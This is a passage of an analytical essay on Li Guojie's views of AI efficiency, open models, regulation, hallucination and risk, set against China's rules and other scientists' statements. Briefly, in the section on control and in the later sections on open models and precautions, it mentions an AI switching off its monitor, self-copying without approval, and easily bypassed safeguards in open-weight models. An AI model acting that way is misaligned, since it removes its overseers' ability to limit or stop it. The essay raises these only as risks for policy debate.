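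Li Guojie's most striking example of efficiency is s1, a model from a Stanford team led by Fei-Fei Li. The team took an existing Alibaba model and trained it on answers from a Google model for 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia processors, spending less than $50 on computing. Li Guojie reports that s1 did better than OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics, but concedes that such a model may be less general. The $50 also excludes what Alibaba and Google had spent on the two models used to make s1, so much of the efficiency that impresses him depends on other companies' earlier spending on scale.

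The open release mattered to Li at least as much as the price. Many companies will not send their data to an outside AI service for fear of giving away trade secrets, and he thinks this may be a basic reason why AI has spread slowly through industry. A company can adapt an open-weight model on its own computers, even offline. He expects whoever embraces openness to win the AI race, and dismisses American warnings about its safety as exaggerated.

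DeepSeek showed how much a company could do with fewer and weaker Nvidia chips, but it did not free China from Nvidia. Li says that Nvidia's real protection is CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on its chips, and that DeepSeek weakened that protection but did not overcome it. V3's engineers wrote some instructions at a lower level than CUDA to save time, but those instructions also work only on Nvidia processors.

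### His advice to China

In January 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, Li complained that China had launched hundreds of models of all sizes, in what the Chinese press called the "hundred-model war". He warned that if their makers merely copied large models on a smaller scale, without serious work on algorithms and data, they would waste computing power and fail to catch up. By August 2024, more than 190 generative AI services had registered with the Chinese authorities.

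Some of that duplication was surely wasteful. But DeepSeek was one of the new companies of 2023, and few officials would have picked it as the winner. If the government had allowed only a few approved companies, it might have excluded DeepSeek. Li's complaint is better advice for companies choosing what to build than for ministries deciding how many companies to allow.

Like the computer scientist Andrew Ng, Li wants developers to spend less effort changing their networks and more improving their training data. Ng says 50 well-chosen examples can be enough for a program that finds defects in factory products. Li recommends building up a data-labelling industry in China, both to create jobs and because medical and industrial data need skilled labellers. This is practical advice for specialised systems, but 50 examples are enough only when a model has already learned a great deal from a larger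 dataset.

Li wants China to have more computing power and to use it better. The cheapest first step is to use idle machines. A centre that raises its use from the 10 to 15% that Li reports to 50% does about four times as much work without buying a chip. Supply has also grown quickly. Li's review gives China's AI computing capacity as 76 EFLOPS in mid-2024, where one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second. By March 2026 it had reached 1,880 EFLOPS, according to CCTV News (2026), in *全球竞逐AI 中国的解法是什么？*, although the two counts may not use the same numerical precision. The broadcaster still describes supply as tight overall, with capacity in the wrong regions and prices too high. Centres can sit idle during a shortage when their machines are too small, too far apart or too hard to program for the waiting jobs.

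Li expects chips specialised for AI to compete with Nvidia's general-purpose processors, and he wants the government to organise a national effort to build software better than CUDA. Chinese manufacturers have since concentrated on connecting large numbers of weaker chips. Yang Jie (2026) reports in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* that Huawei showed a system of 1,024 processors that works as one computer at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. A Sugon executive told Xinhua (2026), in *算力成底座、AI进实验室*, that the company's all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 processors has already supported training runs on about 10,000 of them. This is real progress on hardware, but a working cluster does not show that programmers would choose its software over CUDA if they could buy either.

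According to Li, American investment in AI came to $67.2 billion in 2023, 8.7 times China's. Private investment in generative AI was $22.5 billion in the United States and $650 million in China, or about 35 to 1. He thinks American investors have overpaid for computing power, but that China needs a healthy venture capital market to produce more companies like DeepSeek.

DeepSeek is a poor example for this because its money came from its founder's hedge fund rather than from venture capital. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips, and had never been money. More funding would help start-ups that lack a wealthy backer, but it would not let them buy the chips covered by the ban.

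### The forecasts by late 2026

In February 2025 Li suggested that GPT-5's long delay might mean scaling no longer brought obvious gains. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out in February. Li was therefore partly right, because OpenAI had found better uses for its compute than enlarging the initial training run. But it used more compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the delay was weak evidence that more compute had stopped improving models.

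Li's forecast that AI would become much cheaper has held up very well. Epoch AI (September 2026) estimates in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost less than $8 next year and about 60 cents the year after. This is the strongest evidence for his emphasis on efficiency, though part of the fall comes from better chips and part from small models trained on the answers of large ones.

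The best evidence for scale is that Chinese companies still want more processors after two years of cheaper methods, which should have reduced demand if efficiency could replace compute. A senior vice-president of the chip maker Moore Threads told Yang that models are growing from hundreds of billions of parameters to several trillion, and that demand for chips exceeds supply. His company benefits from that view, but CCTV News, which doesn't sell chips, also describes a shortage. Cheaper answers have led people to ask for more of them. Li foresaw part of this in 2025, when he wrote that running models would eventually need more compute than training them.

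Open-weight models have kept up with closed ones but have not overtaken them. Sebastian Raschka reports in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, leads the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best closed models, all American, are still some months ahead. China has the central place in open AI that Li hoped for, but he was too quick to endorse the view that open models were passing closed ones. The gap cannot settle the argument about scale, because the American lead could come from the companies' greater number of processors or from the methods they keep secret.

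ARC-AGI-3 is closer to Li's own idea of generality. It puts a program into small game-like worlds without instructions, so the program has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all of the worlds, while the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's "ARC-AGI-3" (March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup. OpenAI has not published the model's size or how much compute went into it, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from scale and how much from better training.

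This result is more directly relevant to Li's 20-year forecast. He said many people used "general" to mean the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, and on this test the models' scores rose from almost zero to most of the way up the scale in eight months. The test uses small on-screen worlds, so the score is weak evidence of how the models would perform in kitchens or factories, and developers may have trained them for this kind of puzzle. Li's forecast could still prove right for machines that handle the physical world as well as people do, but it already looks far too cautious for reasoning about new problems on a computer.

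## Risks to society and how far AI should be controlled

Li wants AI to spread quickly although nobody can fully explain it, so he needs a rule for what to permit, and he gives one in a short passage of his January 2025 review. People want to be able to explain AI, he writes, because they feel safe only with a system they can control. They also want it to be autonomous, able to decide for itself what to do, because only then can it adapt to a complicated environment. But he argues that "autonomous" and "out of control" are almost synonyms, and that anyone who wants real autonomy has to give up full control.

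Li Guojie would let people go ahead without a full explanation and watch what happens (边做边看), as long as there is no threat of great harm. But he thinks nobody should be allowed to build some kinds of autonomous AI, and he wants explicit rules and strong supervision for these, as with nuclear weapons and gene editing.

Li overstates the conflict, because "control" can mean either predicting everything a machine will do or only being able to limit and stop it. A robot taxi chooses its own lane and speed, so its owner cannot predict every turn, but can still keep it inside the city and stop it. The main difficulty arises when a system can get around its limits, for example by switching off the program that monitors it.

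Control is also different from explanation. A rider can control a horse without knowing how its brain works, and geologists can explain a landslide they cannot stop. Li comes close to this point when he writes that people really want a system they can trust. He suggests that they look for the reasons behind its outputs to learn when not to trust it. But a model can give a plausible reason for an answer it reached in some other way, so a record of when it has been right and wrong may be a better guide to when to trust it.

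### Who decides that a use is harmless

Li does not say who should judge whether a use could do great harm, or how anyone can judge this in advance. A chatbot that recommends films is easy to judge, but a program that ranks job applicants is harder because each rejection looks minor. A bias appears only when someone compares thousands of rejections, which the company selling the program has little reason to do.

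Watching for harm also works only if the people affected notice it. An agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, may do damage on someone else's computer without the owner knowing it was there. Li does not say whether developers would have to report such cases.

Li cites traditional Chinese medicine as an example of something people can use without explaining it. It explains its results poorly, but people in China have relied on it for thousands of years. This is a fair reply to anyone who would forbid whatever science cannot explain. Western doctors likewise prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked.

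But a remedy can be used for a long time before anyone notices that it does harm. Herbalists had prescribed plants of the birthwort family for centuries when, in the early 1990s, Belgian doctors traced kidney failure in a group of women to slimming pills that contained one of these plants. The plants contain an acid that also causes cancer, often years after the patient has stopped taking them, so a herbalist had little chance of making the connection. China withdrew its approval of one common species in 2003.

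AI does not even have the long record of use that herbs have. A herb stays much the same for centuries, but companies replace their models every few months, and the good behaviour of one model is limited evidence about its successor. Modern drugs are a better comparison. A regulator may approve a drug whose mechanism nobody knows, but only after trials have measured its effects on patients. Li's choice between explaining AI before it is used and monitoring it afterwards leaves out the middle course of testing it before use.

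His comparison with gene editing is more useful because it shows how precise a ban can be. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. China then changed its criminal law. Since 2021, anyone who implants an edited human embryo can go to prison, but scientists may still edit embryos for research.

Li's review does not name any AI system or act that should be forbidden, although other scientists had already proposed some. The computer scientists Andrew Yao (姚期智) and Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). At the group's Beijing meeting in March 2024, ten months before Li's review, the participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system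 should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

Nuclear weapons are a poorer comparison, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and hide, while anyone who has a trained model can copy it. This is a particular problem for Li because he wants Chinese companies to publish their models' parameters. Once they do, no supervisor can prevent a stranger from using those parameters to build a forbidden agent.

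### Complete safety and China's rules

In his January 2024 essay on AI for research, Li complains that two beliefs hold China back, perhaps as much as foreign restrictions on technology do. One is that machine intelligence is nonsense. The other is that AI may create risks beyond human control, so nobody should promote or use it until its results are completely safe and trustworthy. He thinks this demand may come mainly from government departments, but he names no department or rule.

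The closest match is a draft regulation on generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published in April 2023. Under the draft, AI-generated content should be "true and accurate", which no language model could guarantee. The draft also gave companies three months to retrain a model to stop it from repeating forbidden output.

The final version, the Interim Measures, took effect that August and was much milder. Providers must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to improve accuracy and reliability, and the three-month deadline is gone. The rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, which covers most of the scientific work Li was promoting. By the time his essay appeared, the regulator had dropped the requirement that best fits his complaint. Li may have had everyday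 official caution in mind, since many public services still had to pass a security assessment. But these assessments did not keep AI off the market, as the "hundred-model war" shows.

China has since added more detailed rules:

- **February 2024:** A technical standard lists 31 risks and sets pass marks. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. A revised version became a national standard in November 2025.
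- **September 2025:** Providers must label text, images, audio and video made with AI, both with marks that users can see or hear and with data hidden in the file.
- **January 2026:** The amended Cybersecurity Law has an article on AI, which promises support for research and calls for closer monitoring of risks.

A pass mark of 90% is far from complete safety, so the regulator's practice is closer to Li's position than his complaint suggests. But none of the 31 risks in the rules concerns an agent that goes beyond its instructions, which is where Li most wants strict rules. Most concern political content, discrimination, and the rights of individuals and businesses.

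The demand for safety before use also has scientific support. He Jifeng (何积丰), a computer scientist at East China Normal University, has argued for "trustworthy AI" since 2017. He says AI should not be a black box and wants developers to build in safety from the start, partly with formal methods, according to Wang Chun (2026) in the *Science and Technology Daily* article *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”*. Formal methods are mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. They work well for railway signals because engineers can state exactly what must never happen, such as two trains entering the same stretch of track, but nobody can write an equally exact specification for an open-ended task such as writing a good letter to a landlord.

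It therefore makes sense to apply He's standard to the signals and Li's tolerance to the letter. Li concedes a similar point about computer chips, saying that neural networks cannot guarantee the accuracy a processor needs. In the July 2026 video for 21世纪经济报道, Li also made trustworthy AI one of his priorities, so the two men may now disagree less about the aim than about how long people should wait for it.

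### Hallucination and ability

Li's boldest argument against strict rules is that a model's astonishingly correct predictions and its hallucinations are inseparable. He writes that if a government forbids models to hallucinate, their emergent abilities will disappear too. He concludes that China must develop AI while accepting that models hallucinate.

Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, support part of this in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (September 2025). They trace hallucination to the same initial training that gives a model its abilities. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern lets it predict a stranger's birthday. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only this training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

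But a model can decline to answer. Kalai's team argues that developers perpetuate hallucination by using tests that give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, guessing can only help. They propose deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. A model should then answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

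OpenAI published test results with the paper that are hard to reconcile with Li's claim that ability disappears along with hallucination. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. Errors fell by about two thirds, while correct answers fell by only two percentage points. The two models differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment.

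Li is right to oppose an absolute ban on errors, because a model that must never be wrong would have to refuse everything it was less than certain about, and would be of little use. This is a good argument against the April 2023 draft, but a weak one against rules that require fewer errors. In mathematics and programming, developers can let a model guess freely and have a checker reject the wrong guesses, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a drug dose has no such checker.

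### The danger of open models

In his February 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Li accuses leading American AI companies of long exaggerating the dangers of open models to get regulators to restrict those models, but he gives no example. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that sell access to closed models gain if governments restrict free ones. A month later, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and urged the American government to consider bans on Chinese models. However, Meta was then among the strongest supporters of open models, and OpenAI released two of its own that August.

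A warning can be true whatever a company's motive for giving it, and American companies are not the only ones to give this one. In April 2026, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other scientists in their group issued a statement in London, which 清华大学智能产业研究院 published. They call the safeguards inside current models fragile and easy to get round, particularly in open-weight models. This weakness matters more as open-weight models grow. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any other open model when *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) described it in August.

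The London scientists want developers of open models to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, but they do not ask for a ban on these models. They consider removal one of the few precautions available for a model that anyone can download. They expect it to slow the spread of dangerous abilities at best, and not to be enough by itself for long. Someone with the skill, the processors and the right data can train the removed knowledge back in, so the scientists also ask governments to help secure the most worrying data on pathogens.

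Li values the privacy of open models, which lets a factory run one offline without exposing its trade secrets to the developer. But running a model offline also hides a criminal's attacks from the developer, which could otherwise notice them and close his account.

### Jobs, inequality and misinformation

Li writes very little about AI's effects on society in his three essays of 2024 and early 2025. His main suggestion on jobs is the data-labelling industry. In his 2025 review, he cites Scale AI, an American company that employs hundreds of thousands of hourly workers and takes in nearly $1 billion a year. But in his DeepSeek essay, published a month later, he praises R1 for greatly reducing the cost of labelling, which means less paid work for each model. Labelling might still grow if companies train many more models, but it is an unreliable answer to unemployment.

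Other Chinese scholars have written more directly about employment. Wang Fei-Yue, who shares Li's interest in AI for research, thinks the fear of mass unemployment is exaggerated. In *渲染AI带来的就业焦虑，大可不必*, Wang (2025) argues that many alarming reports attribute ordinary changes in an industry to AI or present forecasts as facts. He expects AI to turn activities that nobody is paid for today into new occupations.

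The economist Cai, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, considers disruption inevitable and asks China to improve its welfare system. He also wants to change household registration, which ties many public services to a person's home district and so makes it harder for migrant workers to get help where they live. Nobody can forecast well how many jobs AI will destroy, but his proposals do not depend on knowing this, and workers would benefit from them even if Wang turned out to be right.

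Li touches on inequality mainly between countries and between companies. He says developing countries especially need open models, and hopes that small, cheap ones will let smaller firms take part. 中国电子报 reports that Yao raised a similar concern in July 2025, saying that AI technology was concentrated in a few countries and companies. Li does not discuss how the gains from AI would be divided between owners and workers.

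Li does warn of a financial loss. In his review, he cites a $600 billion gap between what the industry has spent on infrastructure and what it can expect to earn, and predicts that the bubble will burst before steady growth begins. He thinks AI will earn far more than $600 billion in the long run. He may well be right, but companies that go bankrupt before then would not benefit.

On misinformation, the essays cover models' accidental errors but not falsehoods that people spread on purpose. Li's worry about training models on text written by other models is still relevant, because a false statement from one model can enter the training text of the next and reappear with no sign of its origin. In his 2024 article on big data, however, Li had expected such synthetic data to become the main source of training data.

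### The case for earlier precautions

Li also says little about catastrophe. He calls limits on the autonomy of agents a matter of human safety, but does not describe how a disaster might happen. Zeng Yi (2023), an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took the possibility more seriously in *AI会灭绝人类？科技界为什么又发警告？*. He had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He wrote that developers have a duty to make sure AI poses no such risk, or at least to make it as unlikely as they can. He added that the signatories did not want to stop AI, so his position also differs somewhat from that of the people Li complains about.

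Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, told the China Development Forum that AI developers should spend 10% of their funds on studying risk, Yicai reported. He called the risk manageable for now but expects it to grow quickly as AI moves from software into robots and biology, and then into financial and military systems.

Wu Hequan (邬贺铨), like Li a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, worries about models doing jobs rather than just answering questions. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), he says that models lack a real understanding of the physical world and struggle with practical tasks in industry. Li's tolerance of hallucination is much riskier for agents than for chatbots, because an agent may act on a wrong answer before a person has a chance to reject it.

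Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and their colleagues made the strongest case for control in their London statement. They predict that within a year people with very few resources will have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states used to have, and they write that preparing before dangerous abilities appear "must now be the default posture". They ask governments to agree with developers on levels of ability at which a company must test a model and, if necessary, delay its release. They want these levels written into a legal agreement because they consider voluntary promises insufficient. They think delay is especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release.

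This argument is better than the one Li attacks, because it does not require anyone to prove complete safety or explain a black box. It also sets a point at which watching is no longer enough, which Li's own rule does not. But measuring models is difficult, and testers who underestimate one will give the warning too late, while overestimating it delays useful work needlessly.

The Chinese scientist Huang Tiejun, whose academy developed Emu3, calls self-improving AI "feasible but not controllable" in 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), but he objects to exaggerating the risk. He thinks people and AI may coexist rationally because people need food and AI needs electricity. This is weak reassurance, since a shortage of land or power could bring those needs into conflict.

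The best current evidence for Li's patience is that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. But if that is only because models have been too weak to do great harm, it is little evidence that stronger ones will be safe. Models can also improve quickly. In the statement from 清华大学智能产业研究院, the London scientists write that within two years the leading systems went from well below PhD-level experts to above them at planning and troubleshooting laboratory experiments. At that speed, people who follow Li's advice to go ahead and watch may get little warning before the risk rises.
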